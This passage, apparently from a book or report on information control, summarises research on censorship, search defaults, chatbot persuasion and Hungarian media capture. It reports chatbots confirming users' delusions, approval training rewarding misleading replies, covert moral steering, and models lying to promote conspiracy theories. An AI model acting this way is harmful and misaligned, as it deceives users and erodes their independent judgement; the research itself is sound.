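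The quizzes show that students learned facts they had not known, but the experiment doesn't show that their judgement improved in general. The encouraged students with access predicted that the Shanghai stock index would end 2017 at 3,046, and the others predicted about 3,363. It ended at 3,307, so the students with access were further off. They also became too optimistic about American growth. One year's figures are a weak test of judgement, but they show that uncensored news can move people's beliefs further from the truth on some subjects. It is harder to say whether the students' lower trust in the government was more accurate, because no later figure can settle it.

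The results may not apply to the rest of China either. Most of the students attended one of the country's top universities, which had a liberal reputation. They may be unusually curious, which would make the effects larger than among other people. But they were also already well informed and had more to gain from the existing order, which could make the effects smaller.

### Later evidence from Russia and China

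The closest follow-up experiments took place in Russia. In *The Effect of Independent Online Media in an Autocracy*, Enikolopov, Rochlitz and colleagues (2022) gave people free access to TV Rain, the country's only independent online television channel, three weeks before the 2016 parliamentary election. They offered it to internet users in 15 of 42 cities and, separately, to randomly chosen participants in a telephone survey of 1,211 people elsewhere.

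In the telephone survey, the effect depended on where people got their news. Those who relied on traditional media became less likely to vote for the ruling party. Among those who relied on social media, the offer made people who already planned to vote for the ruling party more likely to do so, and everyone else less likely. Access to independent news can therefore strengthen some people's support for a government.

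A later experiment, *Puncturing the Propaganda Bubble*, asked 1,176 Russian adults to analyse state television reports over four weeks. Some analysed only those reports, while others compared them with more balanced coverage. Two weeks later, those who had compared the two were consuming more independent media and liked it more, though they watched as much state television as before. This supports the Beijing finding that a period of guided exposure can raise demand.

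But the effects in Russia were concentrated among people already somewhat sceptical of state media. In Beijing, the students who had been most favourable to the government changed more than the rest, although Chen and Yang warn against relying heavily on comparisons between subgroups. If the Russian pattern is more typical, encouragement has the least effect on people who trust state media, even though they have the greatest need for a second source.

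Demand can also rise outside an experiment. When China blocked Instagram in 2014, many users got tools to keep using it and then visited other blocked sites for the first time. Chang, Hobbs, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, found a similar change during the pandemic. An option that few people use in ordinary times can therefore be valuable in a crisis, if people can tell they are in one. Instagram users could see for themselves that it had stopped working, but the administrator's citizens would learn of most failures from the administrator.

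## Google users paid to try Bing: an alternative one click away

Most of the Beijing students ignored foreign news even when they could open it, but they had grown up behind a firewall. American Google users face no such barrier to Bing, Microsoft's rival search engine, which is free and opens in seconds. Google answers charges of monopoly by saying that people choose it for its quality and that competition is "only a click away", as its chief executive Larry Page put it in 2012.

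Having an alternative one click away means that people could leave Google, but it doesn't explain why they stay. They may prefer Google, or they may never have tried anything else, because many browsers and phones use Google unless people change the setting. Google pays about $26 billion a year to be that default.

To find out which explanation was right, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, ran an experiment with American desktop and laptop users. In spring 2024, 2,354 people installed a browser extension that recorded their searches from two weeks before the experiment began until two months after. The final analysis covers 1,461 of them, about 96% of whom used Google for most of their searches. The researchers randomly assigned these Google users to four groups.

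| Group | People | What the researchers did | Bing's share of searches afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Showed them how to change their bookmarks | 1% |
| Active choice | 149 | Asked which search engine they wanted as their default and helped them set it | 2.5% |
| Paid trial | 1,059 | Offered them $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose | 22% |
| Default change | 136 | Offered them $10 to make Bing their default for two days, then left them alone | 40% |

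The shares include people who turned the money down. The paid-trial figure excludes participants whose Bing pages the researchers had altered.

Only 1.2% of the Google users in the active-choice group switched, so having to choose made almost no difference. This means that few of them had been intending to use Bing but hadn't got round to it.

Using Bing made much more difference. Of the people who switched for two weeks in return for $10, 33% kept Bing when the researchers then asked them to choose. In an exit survey that allowed several answers, 66% of those who kept it said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it.

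In the default-change group, 81% accepted the payment. Of those who switched, 66% were still using Bing after a week and 46% after two months, although the researchers had paid for only two days. Among those who stayed, 38% said they wanted to keep Bing, but 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort.

### Cost, belief or inattention

Someone who would like Bing might still not use it because changing the setting is a nuisance, because she underestimates Bing, or because she never thinks about search engines at all. Allcott and colleagues built a model that includes all three. In simplified notation, a Google user who is paying attention switches if

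*b* − *g* + *t* − *c* > 0,

where *b* is how good she believes Bing is, *g* is how good Google is, *t* is her personal leaning towards Bing, and *c* is the cost of switching, spread over time. Once she has used Bing for two weeks, its true quality replaces her belief. A fraction *φ* of people never pay attention and keep whatever default they have.

Comparing the groups separates these influences. The active-choice group knew no more about Bing than the control group, but had to think about the decision and had help carrying it out. Hardly any of them switched, so the cost of switching must be tiny, estimated in the model at less than half a cent per two weeks.

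The paid-trial group eventually faced the same free choice as the active-choice group, but many of its members had already used Bing. The number of extra users who stayed with Bing in the paid-trial group therefore measures the effect of experience with Bing.

Inattention explains much of the gap between the paid trial and the default change. People in both groups had tried Bing, but only those in the paid trial had to make a decision afterwards. More people had also accepted the two-day offer, and the model accounts for this. It estimates that 34% of people never reconsider their search engine.

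Making people choose has a tiny effect because inattention matters only to people who would otherwise switch. About 2.6% of people who use Google's Chrome browser would pick Bing if they had to choose without trying it, so inattention lowers Bing's share by less than one percentage point. After trying Bing, about 82% would still prefer Google. If Bing were the default, the same inattention would therefore keep 28% of Chrome users on a search engine they liked less.

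### Did people learn, or get used to it?

Trying Bing changed people's valuation of it only slightly. The model estimates that the median Chrome user would need $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks before trying it, and $2.99 afterward. This small difference changed many people's choice because many were close to indifferent. An offer of $1 raised Bing's share to 31%, whereas $25 raised it only to 74%.

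As with the Beijing students, the change could reflect learning or habit. Allcott and colleagues forecast much the same market shares either way, but the difference matters for judging people's choices. Their later choice was better informed if two weeks with Bing taught them something, but if those weeks only formed a habit, the payment shaped their preference and the later choice deserves no more weight than the earlier one.

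One comparison favours learning over habit as the explanation. The researchers offered 33 Bing users $10 to use Google for two weeks, and simply asked another 32 to choose a search engine. Google's share afterwards was 16% in the first group and 18% in the second. If two weeks were enough to form a habit, the first figure should have been higher. Bing users probably knew Google already and had little left to learn, but the groups were too small to support a firm conclusion.

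In another test, which is harder to interpret, the extension secretly reversed the order of the ordinary results on each Bing page for some people in the $10 group. These people rated the relevance of Bing's links only slightly lower than they had before trying it, so they must have expected its results to be nearly as bad as the reversed ones. Yet they kept using Bing almost as often as people who saw the normal pages. The estimated drop was 3.4 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero but could be as large as 9. So finding better links than they expected may not be the main reason people stayed.

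A search engine is what economists call an *experience good*, a product whose quality people can judge only by using it. The experiment didn't show where Google users' low opinion of Bing came from, but nobody had to deceive them to maintain it. Google worked well and they were already using it, so they had no reason to test that opinion by trying Bing.

### The price of putting people on Bing

Allcott and colleagues used the model to simulate several policies for US desktop search. They measured users' gains and losses in dollars, based on the payments people had accepted or refused.

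| Arrangement | Google's share | Gain or loss per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 88.9% | – |
| No switching costs, inattention or mistaken beliefs | 75.8% | +$5.92 |
| Choice screen when people install Chrome | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Bing as the default everywhere | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.1% | +$0.06 |

Google would keep about three-quarters of the market even if everyone were attentive and well informed, so most people who don't use Bing really do prefer Google.

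It isn't entirely genuine, because if Chrome users knew what Bing was like and had to decide, Google's share among them would fall from 98.7% to 82.0%, with about one in six using Bing. But they would gain little, and the average benefit across all Chrome users is 61 cents a year. Most of the $5.92 would go to users of Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is the default. More of them would move to Google, and the average gain among Edge users would be $41.73.

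Making Bing the default everywhere would raise its share by 39 percentage points and leave users much worse off, because many people who strongly prefer Google would never change back. The $73 loss is a conservative estimate because the calculation caps the value of each person's preference at $25 per two weeks. With a $50 cap, the loss would be about $110. A regulator who judged success by uptake alone would choose this policy over the others in the table.

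The delayed choice screen gives people experience of Bing without leaving the inattentive stuck with it. Chrome users would lose at a rate of $83.75 a year for two weeks and then gain 61 cents a year. Allcott and colleagues assume that people go through this once every six years, or 312 weeks, when they replace their computers:

(2/312) × (−83.75) + (310/312) × 0.61 ≈ 0.07.

If people replaced their computers every three years, the policy would cause a loss of about 47 cents a year. It therefore roughly breaks even for users. Any larger benefit would have to come from stronger competition, which the simulation leaves out.

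In the society with the annual vote, nobody can try a different administrator for two weeks. A charter could allow a similar trial by letting a rival run one district's hospitals for a year before the ballot. Patients there could judge from experience, but citizens elsewhere would need reports that the present administrator didn't write.

### Choice screens in practice

The experiment has limits. Its participants were younger, better educated and more likely to use Google than Americans in general, and people who answer surveys for money may be unusually responsive to a $10 offer. It also covered only computers, and the Department of Justice (2023) argued in slides for its case against Google that search defaults have stronger effects on phones.

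Evidence from real choice screens is mostly consistent with the experiment. In *Competition and defaults in online search*, Decarolis, Li and Paternollo found that changes to default settings cut Google's share by less than one percentage point in the European Economic Area and by more than ten in Russia and Turkey. But Vasquez Duque (*The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, 2025) points out that Turkey didn't use a choice screen and that Russia also made Google end its exclusive deals with phone makers. In his review, choice screens moved a dominant company's share by about 2% at most.

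A newer study of choice screens looks more favourable. Since March 2024, the European Union's Digital Markets Act has required phones to show a choice screen for browsers. In *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026) estimate that, starting 15 months after the rule took effect, Firefox use was 113% higher on Apple devices and 12% higher on Android than it would have been without the rule. Two of the researchers work for Mozilla, which makes Firefox and supplied the data.

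Both results can be right, because a small rival can double its users while the market leader loses very little. The gap between Apple and Android suggests that the design matters. Apple showed the screen to people who already owned its devices, while Android showed it mainly on new ones. Later versions of Apple's software also put a newly downloaded browser in the home screen spot where Apple's own had been, so people who chose an alternative were more likely to keep using it.

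Kandula, Cohney and Mayer compare such designs directly in *Competition by Design*, a project they presented in February 2026 at the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Digital Competition Conference*. It has fifteen conditions, nine of them on iPhones. Some participants choose from a list of five search engines, while others get the same list with Google last or without Google. Another group reads about the search engine DuckDuckGo, and another has to change its default search engine and is told to keep the new one for a week. Comparing the last two groups could show whether reading about a search engine can substitute for using it, which Allcott and colleagues didn't test. The researchers were still collecting data when they wrote the paper, which reports no results.

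American courts have so far taken a different approach. Kandula and colleagues report that the judge in the Google case decided in September 2025 not to ban payments for defaults. He limited the contracts to one year and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Search Competition* describes the payments as a central issue in the appeals that followed. When Allcott and colleagues simulated data sharing, in what they call a more speculative part of their work, Google's share stayed at 88.9%. The data would improve Bing's results only slightly, and people who never open Bing would not notice the improvement.

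## What chatbots do to users' beliefs and values: 1.5 million conversations and the experiments beside them

When people ask a chatbot whether a partner is mistreating them or a colleague is spying on them, they can't judge its answer as easily as a search engine's results, because they don't already know the right answer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of damage to users' judgement in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

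They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could disempower her without taking away her right to comment on the plan. It could lead her to believe that the land is scrub, pressure her into putting economic needs first when she cares more about the forest, or draft a public comment for her that doesn't express what she thinks.

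The definition covers much of what an option-preservation mandate leaves out, but it doesn't cover the loss of options. A prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his values counts as empowered, although he has few options. Losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment either, unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. For example, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS isn't disempowered.

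### Rating conversations for potential harm

A transcript seldom reveals a user's authentic values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They compare it to seeing a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about their own health. This control creates a potential for disempowerment, but the patient is disempowered only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers their best interests.

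A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions as none, mild, moderate or severe. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild, and confirming a delusion as severe. Opus also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user who acted on a false belief or came back to express regret.

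More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose test on a four-point scale, because a rater who called every conversation mild would be off by more than one level only in the severe cases. The models rating these conversations with Claude were Claude models themselves, so they may share its blind spots. Anyone who relied on such ratings alone to decide whether to trust Claude would be close to epistemic capture. The human ratings are a partial safeguard, and Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions so others can apply them to other chatbots.

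Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer. About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of use.

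Even at these low rates, a chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would hold about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

Signs of actual harm were less common. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably minimums, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may not return to say so. But false alarms could also inflate rates this low. A rater that wrongly flagged one conversation in 5,000 would produce a figure of 0.02% even if nobody had come to harm.

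When users' beliefs were at risk, Claude had usually agreed with something the user suggested and had seldom invented anything. A user would suggest that relatives or officials were watching them, Claude would emphatically confirm it, and the user would build on the confirmation. When value judgements were at risk, users had nearly always asked for a verdict, such as whether a partner was manipulative. Others asked Claude what to write to a partner and sent its words unchanged. Some of them regretted it at once, and one summary of their complaints includes the phrase "it wasn't me". But most users who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret and went on believing them.

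To study change over time, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics can't fully explain the increase. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rise continued for months afterwards. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving feedback, but the data aren't enough to separate these explanations.

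### Approval from people who have been misled

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, whichever kind it was. Approval was also above average where users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where they seemed to have acted against their values, probably because they often expressed regret in those conversations.

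Approval therefore fell only when people noticed the harm. Companies use people's approval to train chatbots, and small models trained on simulated approval learned to single out the users who rewarded bad advice. Training a chatbot to earn thumbs-ups would encourage some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged, and the users with the most distorted beliefs would not complain.

Sharma and colleagues offer another reading of the high ratings, that people may have a robust desire to defer. They don't regard deference as harmful in itself. Children defer to parents, patients defer to doctors, and an exhausted person may reasonably want someone else to word a difficult message. If people do have this desire, the high ratings partly reflect a service they would still want on reflection. The ratings can't show whether this reading is right, because they apply to whole conversations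 and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that encouraged them to use their own judgement.

Raw approval is also only one ingredient of training. Companies often reward a chatbot according to the scores that a *preference model* gives its replies, like the model that predicted hearts at Meta. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 artificial conversations designed to invite disempowering replies, then used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen replies were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random, so the preference model did not correct the problem, though it also did not amplify it as raw thumbs-ups might have.

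None of this shows how much Claude changed anyone's mind. A user who ends a conversation convinced that the neighbours are spying may have been almost as convinced at the start, and might have found agreement elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues also analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't track a person's beliefs across conversations. To measure a chatbot's effect, researchers have to randomly assign who talks to it and about what.

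### Five minutes on a moral question

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 53 people at the University of Hong Kong. Each participant read about eight questionable acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, and rated each from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating they talked to a chatbot for five minutes, then rated the act again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating without revealing that it was doing so. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. In the other four, the control rounds, a second chatbot talked about something neutral, such as cats and dogs.

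| Average rating | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues report immediate effects with a Cohen's *d* of 0.74 to 1.58. Cohen's *d* compares the size of a change with how much people's answers vary, and by convention 0.8 is large. After 14 to 16 days, the reported effects were above 1 in both directions. On a nine-point scale, people became half a point more lenient or one and a quarter points stricter.

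The immediate shift is fairly convincing, but the evidence that it lasted is weaker. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle anyway when people answer a second time. Among people who had a neutral conversation instead, ratings that started above 5 showed no such drift straight afterwards but had fallen significantly two weeks later. The ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed about where they were over those two weeks, so the gap between the two narrowed, and some of the apparent lasting effect was probably ordinary drift. Teng and colleagues also describe the effect as strengthening over the two weeks, but the change between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant.

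The neutral conversations don't rule out another explanation. Someone who condemns the manager may soften after thinking for five minutes about his reasons, no matter who raises them. A control chatbot that discussed the same act without taking a side would have shown how much of the shift came from the steering.

Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so Teng and colleagues infer that participants did not notice the manipulation. The evidence is indirect, but the inference fits the chatbot's instructions, which were to ask questions and offer considerations, and never to ask for a different rating. After two weeks, participants' views on how much punishment people deserved were no different from the control. The chatbot changed how people rated particular acts, but it is less clear that it changed their underlying values.

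### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Much larger experiments have tested political persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 British adults, most of whom discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. After conversations averaging nine minutes, these participants rated their agreement with that position an average of 9.4 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people who had no persuasive conversation.

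The researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions to see what increased the effect.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.50 |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
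| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |

Tailoring messages to each individual added least to persuasiveness, although many people had feared that AI would persuade this way. Training and instructions mattered more than model size. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which draft reply would change someone's mind, then used it to choose the chatbot's replies. This made a small free model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so an organisation doesn't need a leading laboratory's resources to build a persuasive chatbot.

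The successful methods all packed more checkable claims into the conversation, but they also tended to make those claims less accurate. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when researchers told it to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

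The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it said more false things but was no more persuasive. Models apparently make false claims in these conversations because they are prompted to produce many claims and run short of true ones.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this explanation by making the AI write shorter, slower replies. They first set leading models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and had eight hours of paid preparation. The models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, the models made about 12 claims per conversation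 instead of about 37, and were no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against them.

Persuasion rose with the number of claims, accurate or not. How strongly people suspected the chatbot of making things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it wrote was inaccurate. This is a direct problem for epistemic autonomy, because hardly anyone could check 37 claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants evidently couldn't tell which ones to check.

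A chatbot's ability to change opinions may also be separate from its ability to change behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 people in which chatbots raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. It found no correlation between a chatbot's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. The experiments tested persuading people to act, but if the same is true of persuading people not to act, a system could lead fewer people to take an option without changing anyone's opinion of it, and opinion polls would miss the effect.

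### The same skill against false beliefs

Chatbots can also move people's beliefs closer to the evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people who believed a conspiracy theory explained what had convinced them, and a chatbot then answered those points. Among the 2,190 participants, belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. It appeared even in people with deeply entrenched beliefs and extended to conspiracy theories that the conversation hadn't mentioned. According to Scimex's press summary, *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's checked claims true and none false.

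This is good news for anyone who worries that beliefs, once captured, can't be changed. The participants had probably heard general denials before, but the chatbot could draw on a great deal of information, go through every detail, and address each person's own reasons.

Talking to a chatbot also reduced belief in conspiracy theories that were only days old. For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited 472 believers shortly after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The chatbot lowered belief by about 7 points out of 100 relative to people who discussed an unrelated topic, and by about 6 relative to people who read a list of the known facts.

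Evidence of a longer effect was mixed. When a second attempt on Trump took place two months after the first, people who had discussed the first with the chatbot were less likely to think that the truth about the second would stay hidden. The conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on beliefs about a church shooting that happened shortly afterwards, but people's general belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower.

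Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the chatbot had few facts to offer. It relied less on evidence than it did in conversations about older theories, and more on urging caution, asking questions and recommending credible sources. This approach is sensible, but it might be just as effective against a correct suspicion. In the society with the annual vote, citizens might suspect that the hospital figures were false. The administrator, which publishes the evidence, could truthfully reply that no published evidence supported this suspicion.

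*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether a chatbot persuades better when it argues for what is true. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A fact-checking system classed about nine in ten of the theories as false. The experiments randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against each person's theory. The chatbot's instructions allowed it to lie, except in the third row of the table.

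| Chatbot | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Share of those claims that were false | Change in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | 22.8% | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | 5.9% | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% | −25.3 |
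| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% | −18.5 |

When allowed to lie, the chatbots promoted theories about as well as they refuted them. In the first experiment, people who had been misled rated the chatbot's arguments more highly than did people who had heard the case against the theory, and their trust in AI rose more. This matches the pattern of thumbs-ups in the Claude conversations.

Truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people changed their belief by 40 points or more when the chatbot argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. People who had become more convinced of a theory were also not much more willing to post about it. That limits how far a false belief spreads, but anyone who monitored only public posts would miss much of the change in private belief.

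Developers can also build safeguards that work. GPT-5.2, a fourth model in the last experiment, mostly ignored the instruction to promote a theory and argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points. Telling GPT-4o to be accurate removed about two-thirds of its power to mislead and left its power to correct almost intact, partly because it sometimes looked for accurate support for a theory, found little, and ended up arguing against it.

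The remaining third is harder to deal with, because an accurate chatbot could still select suggestive facts and leave out their context. Even the most accurate quarter of the conversations in favour of a theory increased belief in it. Requiring every statement to be true would therefore reduce the danger but not remove it.

In the first experiment, a second conversation that went through the false claims lowered misled participants' belief by 19 points, to slightly below where it had started. But the researchers arranged that conversation, knew which claims were false, and gave people the correction immediately. Essentially the same kind of model misled people and corrected them, depending on who gave it instructions and what they wanted. If one party controls every chatbot that people consult, they will get the correction only if that party orders it.

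### From one conversation to daily contact

Most of the political persuasion from a single conversation wore off. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Five to ten months after the experiment that compared AI with champion debaters, researchers contacted its participants again. Among those they reached, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

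The participants were also paid to have long conversations about policy. Ordinary users would soon leave a chatbot that lectured them about taxation. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such sustained attention is hard to get outside a paid study, and that a message's reach can matter more than how persuasive it is.

A system in daily contact with a whole population has fewer of these limits. It can renew an effect before it fades, and people bring it their own questions, as the users who asked Claude for verdicts on their partners did. It can also choose its timing. The administrator faces a vote only once a year, so conversations in the week before would have nearly their full effect on polling day, and it wouldn't matter if the effect later faded.

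Nobody knows how the effects of repeated conversations add up. Suppose each conversation moves a person 10 points, 40% of any shift survives a month, and shifts simply accumulate. With one conversation a month, the total levels off at 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 17 points, straight after each conversation. With one a day and the same fading, it levels off at about 330 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. Shifts must therefore stop simply accumulating at some point, because people run out of room to move, get bored or become suspicious, but the experiments don't show when. Frequent users of AI were harder to move in the 2026 conspiracy experiments, which hints that familiarity helps people resist, but people who trusted AI were easier to move, and the two groups overlap.

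Participants in the experiments also kept their other sources of information. After talking to the chatbot, they went back to newspapers, colleagues and relatives who disagreed with it and with one another, which may partly explain why their opinions drifted back. In an ordinary election, rival campaigns could use equally persuasive systems and partly cancel out each other's influence. If one system supplied everybody's answers, it would influence everyone in the same direction, and fewer people would be left to argue against it.

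Such influence would also be hard to detect. Hackenburg and colleagues could detect a shift of 1.9 points only because they had a comparison group that had talked with a chatbot about something else. If everyone used the same system every day, there would be no comparison group, and people would not notice their own opinions moving by two points over ten months.

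## Independent press and public knowledge: Hungary since 2010 and the effect of AI answers

A society can discover that it has taken a wrong course even if only a few people notice, as long as the rest find out. Suppose patients who should have been saved start dying at one of the administrator's hospitals. Four things have to happen before citizens would vote for a change because of those deaths.

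1. Someone detects the failure, such as a nurse who sees that too many patients are dying.
2. Someone makes it public, so that people who have never been near the hospital hear of it.
3. Someone attributes it correctly. If citizens blame a hard winter for deaths that the administrator's staffing plan caused, they have no reason to replace the administrator.
4. Someone presents an alternative, and people learn that others support it too.

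Critics of the authorities find and report many of the failures that become public. People who think all is well seldom look for failures, and the authorities have reason to keep quiet about those they find.

### What dissent contributes

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that dissenters are useful because their opinions may be true or partly true, and that even mistaken dissenters are useful because people who never hear a false opinion defended forget why they disagree with it. Mill also thought people should hear an argument from someone who believes it, because opponents rarely make the best case for it. By that standard, citizens who knew the administrator's critics only through its own summaries would be poorly informed, even if it tried to be fair.

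The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson treats democracy as a way to solve shared problems by experiment. In "The Epistemology of Democracy" (2006), she discusses village forestry groups in South Asia that largely excluded women, although women gathered much of the firewood and knew things about the forest that the men did not. People in different positions notice different failures, so a society learns more if it hears from all of them. Since any decision may turn out badly, Anderson also wants dissent to continue after the vote, through the press, petitions and protests.

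A government that controls the news can lose such feedback and mislead itself as well as its citizens. Amartya Sen observed that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press. During China's famine of 1958 to 1961, local officials exaggerated their harvests and no newspaper contradicted them. According to Sen, at the height of the famine the government believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. The administrator might likewise not know that its own hospitals were failing.

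The economists Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess tested part of this argument with data from 16 Indian states between 1958 and 1992. When food production fell by 10%, public food distribution rose by about 1% in a state with median newspaper circulation, and by about 2.3% in a state where circulation was higher than in three-quarters of the others. States with many newspapers also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't prove that newspapers caused the whole difference. Sen noted that India's press did much less about everyday malnutrition, which kills people without producing a sudden event to report.

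Even when everyone knows about a failure, they may not know how many others want a change. To explain why revolutions surprise people, the economist Timur Kuran supposed that each person hides their opposition until enough others show theirs. In a group of ten, for example, one person might protest whatever the others do. Two more would join once 20% of the group was protesting, and the other seven would need 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 100%. One protester is only 10% of the group, so nobody else would join.

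Suppose the second person becomes slightly bolder and needs only 10%. She joins the first, which brings in the third, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. Hardly anyone's opinion has changed. Neither the group's members nor an observer who saw one protester in ten the day before could have known how close the group was to revolt.

### How the Hungarian press changed hands

Hungary tested how far a government can weaken these functions while elections continue. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and governed for 16 years. Dragomir (2023), in *Media Capture in Europe*, calls Hungary a "textbook case" of media capture, which he divides into control of the regulator, public broadcasting, state funding and private ownership. The main steps were these:

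- **2010–2011.** Parliament created a new media regulator and filled its council with people Fidesz had nominated. It also centralised the public broadcasters, and the state news agency began giving its reports to other outlets free of charge.
- **February 2015.** Lajos Simicska, who owned the conservative daily Magyar Nemzet, publicly broke with Orbán. Other businesspeople close to the government then bought or founded outlets.
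- **October 2016.** The owner of Népszabadság, the largest opposition daily, closed it overnight, and soon afterwards sold the company to a firm linked to an ally of Orbán.
- **November 2018.** Pro-government owners donated more than 400 outlets to one foundation, KESMA. The government exempted the merger from competition review.
- **July 2020.** Most of the journalists at Index, a leading news site, resigned after its editor's dismissal. Many of them founded a new site, Telex.

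State advertising helped to pay for outlets friendly to the government. CIMA's *Soft Censorship and State Capture in Hungarian Media* (2015) warned of "creeping strangulation" of the independent press through financial pressure.

Advertising figures alone can't prove favouritism, because a state company may pick the newspaper with the most suitable readers. In *Media Capture Through Favor Exchange*, Szeidl and Szucs (2021) addressed this by examining how advertising changed when ownership or political connections changed. Their 2016 draft also compared state-owned companies with private ones. If private advertisers give a newspaper 30% of their business and state companies give it 60%, its readership is unlikely to explain the difference. Szeidl and Szucs found that state companies strongly favoured connected newspapers and billboards under right-wing governments, but not under left-wing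 ones.

They also found that the connected newspaper returned the favours. It covered corruption less than the opposition newspaper did before Simicska and Orbán fell out, but not afterwards. A 2017 draft adds that the advertising favours ended at the same time. An owner's political convictions seldom change suddenly, so the timing suggests that the newspaper had been trading coverage for advertising. But Simicska also had a new grievance against Orbán, which could explain part of the change.

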